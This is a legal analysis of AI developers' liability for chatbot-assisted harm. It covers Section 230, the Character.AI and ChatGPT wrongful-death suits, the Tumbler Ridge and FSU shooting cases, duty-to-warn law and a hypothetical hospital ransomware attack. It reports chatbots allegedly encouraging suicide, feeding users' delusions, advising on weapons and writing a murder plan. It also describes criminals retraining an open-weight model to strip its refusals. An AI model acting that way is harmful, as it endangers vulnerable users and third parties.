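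Critics have a reasonable objection because the statute provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under a conflicting state law. Nguyen replied that the sentence was missing from the original House bill and that a congressional report described the later changes as "minor modifications". EFF, a digital rights group, calls the result absurd and contrary to the court's own earlier rulings. Techdirt says the decision allows more than 3,000 suits to go forward and argues that the cost of fighting a case will push websites to delete lawful material. EPIC, a privacy group, explains that the usual rule exists because a separate appeal over each ruling would make lawsuits longer and more expensive.

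The ruling does not change which claims Section 230 bars, and a trial judge can still dismiss a barred claim at the start. The ruling matters most when the law is unclear. If a federal court in California rejected an AI developer's Section 230 defense, the developer would probably have to hand over its internal documents and go through a trial before an appeals court considered that defense.

Eight days after the ruling, Meta went on trial before Gonzalez Rogers in a suit that 29 states had brought in 2023. The states accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use by children, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, but legal experts thought that very unlikely (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states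 in landmark trial*).

Meta settled on 26 August, and Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. It will pay about $5 billion more if rival platforms adopt similar protections. Ortutay and Chan report that, according to Meta, this condition also requires YouTube and TikTok to pay a matching amount between them.

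Many of the agreed changes would not require Meta to judge what a post says. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these terms for users under 18, among others:

- a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
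- no display of how many likes a post has received
- the option of a feed that does not use an algorithm to personalise it

An independent auditor will check that Meta complies. The settlement also prohibits Meta from misleading people about its safety features. Section 230 would have given Meta little protection against that part of the states' case, because a company's statements about its own product are its own speech.

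The second Los Angeles trial ended when Meta settled during jury selection on 30 October and Snap settled on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Because settlements leave the legal question unanswered, the appeal in K.G.M.'s case is important for other claimants.

### Text that a model generates

When a chatbot's reply helps someone commit a crime, Section 230 protects the developer only if the reply counts as information from somebody else. A hosted chatbot probably qualifies as an interactive computer service. A developer whose open-weight model runs on a user's laptop may not be providing a service at all. A website that stores weights uploaded by others has a much stronger claim to immunity for those files.

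The argument for covering generated text is that a model only rearranges what its sources and users supply. Other people wrote most of the text that the developer used to train it, and the user decides what to ask for. The statute gives this argument some support, because its definition of an interactive computer service includes suppliers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or reorganise and translate it. Congress evidently expected a protected service to do more than pass messages along unchanged.

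Courts have also protected services that automatically transformed other people's information. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched for his name on Google and found it beside the words "indecency with a child". The words came from a different case listed next to his, and Google's software had run the two extracts together. The Sixth Circuit held Google immune. In 2019 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., protected search engines that had turned fraudulent locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map, because the underlying information came from the locksmiths.

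The opposing argument relies on the words "in whole or in part". A user who asks for a plan to attack a building has not supplied the plan. The user may share responsibility for the reply, but the statute allows more than one person to be responsible for creating the same information. The developer also chose the training data and shaped how the model answers questions. A chatbot that invents a criminal conviction may be adding something that none of its sources contained, unlike a map pin that repeats a location a locksmith supplied. In *Roommates.com*, Kozinski wrote that a website becomes responsible for libel if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting.

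The argument that the developer helps to create the output is stronger when the model composes the harmful part. If a fraudster pastes in a finished letter and asks for a Spanish translation, the developer has a good claim to immunity because the fraud came from the user. That claim is weaker if the fraudster asks for a convincing letter from a bank, because the model then writes the deception. The hardest case may be a model that repeats a published recipe for a poison almost word for word, because the dangerous information came from someone else, even though the user never saw the source.

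*Anderson* makes immunity harder for AI developers to claim in the Third Circuit. The court treated TikTok's selection of other people's videos as TikTok's own speech, so it is unlikely to treat sentences written by a model as someone else's. A developer also weakens its claim to immunity if it argues under the First Amendment that a model's replies express the company's own views.

Wyden and Chris Cox both said in 2023 that Section 230 does not protect what generative AI produces. They had filed a brief supporting Google in *Gonzalez*, so they believe the section covers recommending a user's video but not composing a new answer. Their view helps show the law's purpose, but courts interpret the text that Congress passed and give little weight to what its drafters say decades later. Justice Gorsuch made a similar suggestion during the argument in *Gonzalez*, but it was not a ruling.

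No American appeals court appears to have decided the question, partly because developers in the early chatbot suits tended to rely on other defences. A German court has ruled on a similar one. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. The Regional Court of Munich treated the summaries as Google's own content and temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims, as Techdirt reported in July 2026. The court found that the software had confused the publishers with other companies and made connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. The decision does not interpret Section 230, but an American judge would have to consider the same facts to decide whether the information came from someone else.

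Congress could settle the matter by amending the statute. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to remove immunity for claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it quickly that December, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. The bill's wording was so broad that a social network might have lost immunity for posts its users had merely polished with a built-in writing tool. A narrower bill could have removed immunity only for the words the tool added.

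In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal all of Section 230 two years after the bill became law. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then. Repeal would end the dispute over generated text, but it would also bring back the uncertainty that services faced after *Stratton Oakmont*. Neither bill would make a developer automatically liable for a user's crime, because the victim would still have to prove negligence, a defective product or another recognised wrong.

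## Lawsuits against AI developers over what their models helped users do

Dozens of people are suing AI developers over harm involving chatbots, and the reach of Section 230 remains unsettled. No American court appears to have held a developer liable after a trial for harm that a chatbot helped a user do. Courts have so far decided only which claims can go ahead and in which court, so most of the facts in these cases are still allegations.

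### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most influential ruling came in a lawsuit over a user's own death. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk with fictional characters. In their last exchange, in February 2024, he asked what would happen if he came home to the character right then, and the chatbot urged him to. He took his own life moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

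On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed. She was deciding only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim, not whether the app had caused the boy's death. She did hold that the defendants owed a duty of care sufficient for a negligence claim (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*).

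Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, which would have put it outside product liability law. Conway treated it as a product because Garcia objected to specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One of Garcia's complaints was that the app did not properly check users' ages. Conway did not extend product liability law to the ideas the characters expressed, so her ruling is consistent with the decision that the mushroom guide's contents were not a product.

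She also let product claims proceed against Google as a component supplier. Open-weight developers and developers whose models run inside other companies' apps could face the same argument. A component supplier is normally liable only if the component itself is defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product.

Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She left the company free to raise the First Amendment argument again with more evidence, so Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) slightly overstates the ruling when it describes her as having rejected that argument.

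Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, and the case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Other judges do not have to follow it. The parties to a similar case in Colorado reached an agreement in principle the same month.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had become his suicide coach. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

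On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy in San Francisco ordered that one court should manage the Raines' case and 11 others from around California. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) calls them the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it is defective. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service". The claimants who asked for coordination blame ChatGPT's memory of personal details, its humanlike manner and its tendency to agree with users.

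On 14 October, lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco and expected them to be added to the group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

Most of the coordinated cases concern harm to users, but one concerns a user who killed someone else. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, after hundreds of hours of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Adams's estate alleges that the chatbot reinforced his belief that his family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court over his suicide. Courthouse News quotes an allegation that the chatbot helped create a world with Soelberg "at the center as a warrior with divine purpose".

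OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the case brought by the son's estate or pause it until the mother's case in state court had finished. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Federal courts defer to state courts in this way only in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg doubted that the mother's case would settle every issue in the son's.

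Seeborg's ruling was procedural, but one of his reasons bears on harm to third parties. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which danger the company knew about, and he noted that the known risk of violence to others may differ from the known risk of self-harm. Evidence that OpenAI knew its chatbot could worsen suicidal thoughts would not necessarily prove that it knew a user might kill someone else.

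### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, and Reese Gourley, who was injured, have each sued OpenAI in federal court. *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026) covers Gourley's case.

Both women allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026. He has said the chatbot advised on guns and ammunition, and on when and where the gunman would find the most people. OpenAI has said ChatGPT gave factual answers available elsewhere and did not encourage violence. After the attack, the company identified an account it linked to the suspect and passed the information to the police.

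OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it had neither knowledge of the danger nor a duty to warn. There are no reports that its staff had read the gunman's conversations before the shooting. A lack of knowledge would probably defeat a claim for aiding and abetting, but negligence also covers what a reasonable company should have known. Joshi can argue that OpenAI should have built a system that could recognise danger from a series of questions. Many students ask when a building is busy, and many gun owners ask how a pistol works, but someone who asks both in one conversation, especially after discussing earlier mass shootings, is much more worrying. Experts and probably a jury would have to consider whether ChatGPT could have recognised the danger in these conversations without also stopping many harmless ones.

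### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

The Tumbler Ridge claimants have stronger evidence of knowledge. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had repeatedly described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, but it did not call the police. OpenAI later said that the account had not met its threshold for a referral, an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger stepbrother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded. OpenAI says it discovered her second account only after the shooting.

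In April 2026, families filed seven suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Pupils and teachers who survived filed 30 more in September, bringing the number of injury suits against OpenAI above 50, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The survivors accuse OpenAI of negligently failing to call the police and of giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement", the language of aiding and abetting. British Columbia filed its own suit later in September. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

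The claimants say the chatbot listened to Van Rootselaar and also gave her practical help. In November, *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot had called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on making it work better. CP24 notes that the magazine relied on unnamed sources.

According to Weichel, OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. These questions suggest that OpenAI will argue that other people had better chances to prevent the attack. The claimants have good reasons to prefer California. OpenAI's managers and internal documents are there, and Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

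OpenAI also argues that no law required it to report the conversations or the shooter's crimes, and that it does not owe a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. In a filing whose unredacted version became public in December, it accused the claimants of quoting the conversations selectively. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

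OpenAI can cite those numbers to answer the charge that it built a chatbot without working safeguards, but the claimants can use them too. The model treated a request as unsafe each time it refused, and a reasonable company might have asked why one person had prompted so many refusals. The total also does not show what the model did with the requests it answered, and a company that refuses many unsafe requests can still be negligent in answering another.

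The two sides also disagree about the effect of an update to ChatGPT in autumn 2025. The claimants say it made violent material easier for Van Rootselaar to obtain. OpenAI says she received several safety messages in a row, complained that the new model was bad and said she would use another company's AI. According to OpenAI, her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. If that is right, OpenAI can argue that its safeguards drove her away months before the attack, though the claimants can reply that she might already have had the help she wanted.

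Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in San Francisco has not yet decided whether the suits can proceed. On 3 December she rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the conversations secret and ordered most of them released on 8 December. She allowed narrow redactions that the claimants had requested, including of "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives and other weapons. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT replied to a user who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. The ruling concerned public access to court records and did not establish that the replies caused any harm.

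### Does a therapist's duty to warn fit?

The argument over calling the police goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which California's Supreme Court decided in 1976. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff, who was spending the summer in Brazil. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior ordered no further action, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her that October, soon after she returned.

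There is generally no duty to warn, but the court applied an exception for a defendant who has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. A therapist has such a relationship with a patient. If he concludes that the patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have concluded it by the standards of his profession, he must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court thought saving a life mattered more than confidentiality in therapy.

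The same judges held that the campus police owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar, even though they had been told of the danger and had detained Poddar. OpenAI wants Corley to view the company similarly, as an organisation that received alarming information about a stranger.

The claimants can answer that Van Rootselaar was hardly a stranger. She confided in ChatGPT over a long period, and it replied with sympathy and advice, as a counsellor might. But ChatGPT was not a professional exercising judgment, and the employees who reviewed her account never spoke to her. A therapist can question a patient and is trained to tell a fantasy from a plan. OpenAI's reviewers had only the text, from a service with 700 million weekly users by August 2025. A broad duty to report could send the police to the homes of many novelists and unhappy people who would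 have hurt nobody. It might also make unhappy people less willing to mention violent thoughts.

California has also narrowed the duty since 1976. One county released a young offender who had said he would kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The state's Supreme Court held in 1980 that the county had no duty to warn because there was no identifiable victim. A later statute generally limits a therapist's liability to cases where the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. A user's talk of shooting people at some school would not meet that standard, but it might if the user named the school and the day. Florida's courts have been more sceptical, and one of its appeals courts refused in 1991 to adopt *Tarasoff* at all.

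An AI company therefore has a strong case against a general duty to report users whose conversations are alarming. The comparison with a therapist is stronger when the company's staff have read the conversations and concluded that somebody is in danger, as the Tumbler Ridge claimants say happened. It would be stronger still if the company also knew who the likely victim was.

A woman suing OpenAI under the name Jane Doe says she had warned the company about a user who was stalking her. She alleges that he used GPT-4o to write false reports, in the style of a clinician, portraying her as disturbed and dangerous. He sent them to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. A criminal court found him unfit for trial and committed him to a mental-health facility, then ordered his release because the state had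 taken too long to move him there from jail. Two days later, Doe asked for an emergency order against OpenAI in *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026). OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts. Given the warning she describes, a duty to Doe would not require the company to guess which of its users were dangerous or whom they might attack.

OpenAI may also say that privacy law discouraged it from reporting users. In the dispute over the Tumbler Ridge conversations, it relied on the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT. Even where the Act applies, it allows, but does not require, a provider to alert the police in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI could respond that there was no emergency in June 2025, eight months before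 the shooting.

### When the user commits a deliberate crime

The claimants do not need to prove a special relationship like the one in *Tarasoff* if they can show that ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely or more deadly. California requires such a relationship when the defendant merely failed to protect someone from a danger that others created, but a defendant whose own conduct created or increased the danger owes an ordinary duty of care.

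California's leading example is *Weirum v. RKO General*, from 1975. A Los Angeles radio station offered a cash prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced each other to follow him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners, but the state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against it because its broadcasts had encouraged the reckless driving that caused the death.

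OpenAI can cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision about a man who died after buying drugs from a dealer he had met through an online forum. The forum had recommended groups to him and notified him of replies. The court held that these features did not create a risk of harm, because the forum offered them regardless of what its users were discussing. A chatbot that supplies its own advice about a weapon does more than the forum did, though one that answers an ordinary question about a building's opening hours is closer to it.

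Even if a court finds that OpenAI had a duty, the company can still argue that the shooter's decision to murder people broke the chain of causation. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, this argument fails when the risk of the crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as in the sale of a crowbar to a self-declared burglar. The claimants say that a chatbot should refuse to help plan a shooting because the user might carry it out, so the shooting cannot excuse the company.

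Florida's Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997). A visibly drunk man bought a rifle from K-Mart and used it to shoot his former girlfriend, leaving her paralysed. The court held that she could sue K-Mart for negligently selling him the gun, even though he had fired it deliberately.

In 1997 a 14-year-old killed three fellow pupils in Paducah, Kentucky, and the victims' parents sued the makers of violent video games, a film and some websites he had used. The Sixth Circuit ruled against the parents in *James v. Meow Media* (2002), holding that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the shooting and that the boy's own act had broken the chain of causation. The companies had sold the same material to huge audiences and knew nothing about him. OpenAI is in a similar position if a user who later turns violent has asked only ordinary questions. But in the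 Tumbler Ridge case it had singled out one user because of what she was writing about violence, so it will find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

The claimants must also show that OpenAI's conduct made a difference, with separate evidence for each thing they say it did wrong. For the claim about ChatGPT's advice, they have to connect a particular reply to the school shooting. If ChatGPT helped to improve an ammunition device that the shooter never used, that reply caused none of the injuries. OpenAI can also argue that the shooter could have found the same information elsewhere. That argument is stronger for a fact from a gun manual than for step-by-step help with a faulty part.

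The claimants argue that OpenAI should have called the police, and they have to persuade a jury that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented the attack the following February. Officers might have visited, found no crime and left. But they had already been to the home several times over mental-health concerns, so they might have taken a report about gun violence more seriously than one about a stranger. Police records will probably matter as much as OpenAI's on this question.

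Causation may be easier to prove in a case that Law360 reports in *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. The claimant alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it. If the woman followed the plan, a jury could compare it with what she did, much as the families in *Rice* compared the murder manual with James Perry's crimes.

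### The free-speech objection

OpenAI can argue that making it pay for ChatGPT's answers punishes speech. Courts have often protected publishers and broadcasters from liability when people copied what they read or saw. In 1981 a California appeals court rejected a negligence claim against NBC by a girl whose attackers had allegedly imitated a scene in a television film, because the film had not incited the attack. But the radio station in *Weirum* also raised a First Amendment defense, and the court rejected it, saying that the Amendment does not excuse a physical injury merely because the defendant caused it with words.

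One reason for protecting books and films is that liability would deprive everyone of them because of what a few people did. The judges in *Rice* had that danger in mind when they distinguished the murder manual from material for a wide audience. A chatbot's reply goes to one person, and the model can take into account what that person has just said about killing people. It could refuse that person without depriving other users of anything, whereas a publisher cannot withhold a chapter from a single reader.

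That answer works better for some safeguards than others. If a developer can make its model safer only by refusing every question about guns, a court that required this would be restricting a whole subject rather than one dangerous conversation, and hunters and novelists would lose information too. The Florida claimants could face this problem if the gunman's questions looked innocent when he asked them. Joshi's argument that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct is more convincing if she can show when the conversation had plainly become a plan.

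The objection does little to weaken the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. That claim is about what the company did with information it already had, so its merits would be the same if ChatGPT had refused all of Van Rootselaar's requests.

### Claims by the states

State governments have mostly avoided these problems by suing over what OpenAI said about ChatGPT. In June 2026 Florida became the first to sue, accusing the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, and failing to warn users that it could be dangerous, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). On 14 October eight more states sued separately: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas sued later that month under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman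 Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without foundation that its products were safe, particularly when addressing parents. The states cite conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged delusions. They also say that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety by rating its app for ages 12 or 13 and over, and by promising computing power for safety research but not delivering it. Some of their other claims concern children's data, and Iowa also makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

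A deception claim avoids several obstacles that injured people face when they sue. A company breaks the law by misleading consumers, so a state usually does not have to show that a false statement led to a particular shooting, and a gunman's later decision does not defeat the claim. The state does not need *Tarasoff* to establish a duty, because the statute itself forbids deception. The law on misleading advertising covers both products and services, so it does not matter which ChatGPT is. Section 230 offers little protection because OpenAI wrote its own marketing, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

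The states still have to prove that OpenAI made statements likely to mislead people about something important to them. The claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" may be too vague. An age rating is more specific, and a parent may well rely on one. The promise about computing power is also specific, but OpenAI can argue that few people chose a chatbot because of it.

Even complete success would do little for the families in Tumbler Ridge or Tallahassee. Civil penalties normally go to the state, and nothing OpenAI told its customers misled the victims. But a state can also ask for an order that changes how the company behaves. In August Uthmeier sought one for Florida that would temporarily ban OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety approval and limit how ChatGPT interacts with minors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT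 Development* (2026). A judge who found the marketing deceptive could easily justify ordering OpenAI to correct it. To justify halting development, Florida would need to show that new models are dangerous, which would raise many of the disputes about evidence that a deception claim otherwise avoids.

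## One misuse tested against each rule, for hosted and open-weight models

The suits against OpenAI involve different harms, states and claims, so the rules behind them are easier to compare using one invented case. An extortion gang wants to lock a hospital out of its computers and demand a ransom. A general-purpose AI model helps the gang plan the break-in and writes some of its software. The hospital's systems go down for four days, ambulances have to go elsewhere, and a stroke patient suffers brain damage because treatment comes too late. The police never find the gang, so the patient sues the model's developer.

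The hospital could sue too, but many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as a ransom or the income from cancelled operations. The patient's physical injury is a better basis for a claim. The developer would probably blame the hospital for poor security, which in many states could reduce the developer's share of the damages but would not normally end the case.

### A hosted model and a flagged account

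Suppose the gang has an ordinary paid account with a hosted model. The developer's monitoring system flags the account, and three weeks before the attack an employee reads the conversations. He concludes that the user is probably preparing to extort a hospital, though he cannot tell which one. His managers put off a decision and leave the account open, and the model continues to help the gang.

The developer would win easily under the intent rule from *Cox*, because it never promoted the model to criminals and the model has many lawful uses. Leaving the account open shows indifference at most. To win, the patient would need evidence like an internal message welcoming the gang's business.

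Under the control rule, the patient could easily show that the developer could supervise the gang, because the developer could read the gang's conversations and close its account. Direct profit would be easier to prove if the gang paid by the amount of text rather than a flat fee. The claim would almost certainly fail anyway, because vicarious liability outside copyright normally requires a relationship like employment, and the gang did not work for the developer.

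Aiding and abetting is a much closer case. The developer knew that a particular customer was planning a particular kind of crime, and its model gave direct help. Replies from before the employee's review are weak evidence that the company knowingly assisted, so the patient would focus on the three weeks after it. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, thought it "nearly impossible" to prove a developer's state of mind at the scale of modern systems, but added that wilful blindness might be enough if a company knew of specific instances connected with a crime. An account that an employee has read comes close to that exception. The developer would answer that deciding slowly does not show that it wanted the crime to succeed. That answer would probably work under the federal approach in *Taamneh*, but in a state that requires only knowledge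 and substantial help, a judge might well leave the question to a jury.

Section 230 probably does not protect the developer from liability for plans and software that its own model generated. Arguing that closing an account is the kind of decision publishers make would not help the developer if the harmful text came from the model.

The free-speech defence depends on what the model supplied and when. A general explanation of how hospital networks operate resembles a passage in a manual. A working attack program is more like DeCSS, the DVD-unlocking software, which the court in *Corley* let Congress ban because of what it did. The gang's stated purpose also matters, because advice to someone who has said they plan a crime is much closer to speech integral to that crime. Henderson and colleagues note that courts generally require more than carelessness to hold a defendant liable for speech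 that led to a death. The defence would therefore probably fail for help the model gave after the review, but it might succeed for some earlier replies.

Negligence is the patient's best claim. The developer's own service increased the danger, so the patient does not need the special relationship that *Tarasoff* required. A reasonable company that believed a customer was about to extort a hospital would at least have suspended the account. The patient could also claim negligent entrustment, as Jane Doe did against OpenAI in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). But it is unclear whether giving someone access to software counts as entrusting them with a dangerous thing.

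Causation would be the hardest part to prove. The developer would say that the gang could have switched to another model or finished the job unaided. The patient could compare the logs with the attack. A suspension would probably have made a difference if the gang used a program that the model wrote a week after the review, but it would have changed nothing if the gang already had everything it needed. The claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss, but the result at trial is much harder to predict.

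For a design claim, the patient must also persuade the court that a hosted model is a product. The flag would support the claim because it shows that the developer's own software could detect the danger. The patient could propose a safer design in which such a flag suspends an account until someone reviews it. The developer would reply that consultants hired by hospitals to test their networks trigger the same flag. Experts would have to estimate how many lawful users the safer design would lock out, and the case could go either way.

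### An open-weight model without its safeguards

Now suppose the developer trained its model to refuse requests for help with attacks, then published the weights. The gang downloads a copy, retrains it to stop refusing, and runs it on its own computers without anyone at the developer ever hearing of the gang.

The patient would almost certainly lose under the intent rule, the control rule and the law of aiding and abetting. A developer that trains its model to refuse has discouraged crime rather than encouraged it. A licence that forbids criminal use gives the developer a right to object but no practical means of stopping anyone. The developer also cannot knowingly help a gang it has never heard of. Henderson and colleagues consider a third party who retrains a model for harmful purposes a more plausible defendant, if that person's state of mind can be proved. If the gang bought its copy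 from someone who advertised it for extortion, the patient should sue the seller.

Prosecutors are also unlikely to pursue the original developer. In September 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the authorities should not punish people who lawfully created a model that a criminal later changed, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

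Section 230 may not cover a model running on the gang's own machine, although Henderson and colleagues note that a trivial change, such as letting the model check the time online, might make it an interactive computer service as the law defines one. Even then, the developer would have to show that the harmful text came from someone else. It could point to the gang's retraining material, but the model's ability to write the attack software came from the developer. Henderson and colleagues also think that a company hosting only other people's models probably has immunity for them, even if the models' creators do not.

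The free-speech defence is stronger than for the hosted model. Publishing weights makes them available to everyone, so damages for the release could deprive researchers and businesses, as well as criminals, of the model. The developer would have to show that the weights express something to the people who study them, and the encryption and printable-gun cases leave that uncertain.

A negligence claim would have to focus on the decision to release the model. The patient would want to know whether the developer tested what the model could do without its refusals, and what the tests showed. Retraining is easy to foresee, because users do it routinely. The developer would still argue that the gang's alterations broke the chain of causation. Henderson and colleagues think blaming a third party makes more sense the more it modifies a system, but they add that a plaintiff could still argue in negligence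 that the developer should have taken reasonable precautions against such manipulation.

The availability of other models may matter more, because if the gang could have downloaded an equally capable one elsewhere, this release probably made no difference. The patient's claim would be much stronger if the developer's own tests had shown that its model was far better at attacking networks than anything else in circulation, and it had then published the model. Without facts like these, the claim would probably fail.

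Courts have considered the removal of safeguards before, in product liability cases. In 1980 New York's highest court ruled for the maker of a plastic-moulding machine after a factory cut a hole in the safety gate and a worker injured his hand. The court held that manufacturers do not have to make safety features impossible to bypass. But in 1986 the court let a claim continue over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because there was evidence that the maker had deliberately designed the truck to work without the guard.

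The developer would rely on the moulding machine case, and the patient would rely on the forklift case. Open-weight developers publish their models partly so that people can retrain them, which supports the patient's claim. But a developer that expects customers to teach a model medical vocabulary has not necessarily designed it to work without refusals. New York also recognises a duty to warn about some foreseeable alterations, but an extortion gang would ignore a warning. The design claim would probably fail, though less certainly than the claim for aiding and abetting.

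The table gives the likely results. The first two rows assume that a court would apply the copyright rules to an injury case, which it probably would not do.

| Rule | Hosted model, flagged account | Open-weight model, safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Almost certainly no liability, because the developer encouraged nothing | Almost certainly no liability, unless the developer promoted the model for crime |
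| Control | Control is clear, but direct profit depends on pricing | Almost certainly no liability, because the developer loses control on release |
| Aiding and abetting | Uncertain; the help given after the review matters most | Almost certainly no liability, because the developer knew nothing of the gang |
| Section 230 | Probably no immunity for what the model wrote | Probably no immunity for the developer, but probable immunity for a website hosting the weights |
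| Free speech | Defence probably fails for help given after the review | Uncertain, but stronger because the release reaches everyone |
| Negligence | The patient's best claim; causation is the main difficulty | Probably fails, unless the release added a serious danger that the developer could foresee |
| Design defect | Uncertain; depends on false alarms and on whether the model is a product | Probably fails, because the gang altered the model |

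### How a model differs from earlier tools

The model in the hospital case produces the help itself, whereas Sony's recorder copied whatever programme its owner chose and AOL carried messages that other people had written. This is the main reason Section 230 is unlikely to protect the model's developer, and why *Taamneh*, which concerned videos and posts from ISIS and its supporters, is an imperfect guide.

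The model also adapts its help to the user. Every buyer of *Hit Man* got the same 130 pages and had to work out how to apply them, but the gang can describe an obstacle in the hospital's network and get a suggestion for dealing with it. A record of that exchange could make causation much easier to prove than it is for a book. It could also help the developer by showing that the gang ignored the suggestion.

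Makers of ordinary tools such as crowbars can seldom prevent bad uses without losing good ones. An AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests and answer others, so a claimant can argue that a safer design was possible. But refusals are unreliable, and a burglar and a locksmith may ask the same question.

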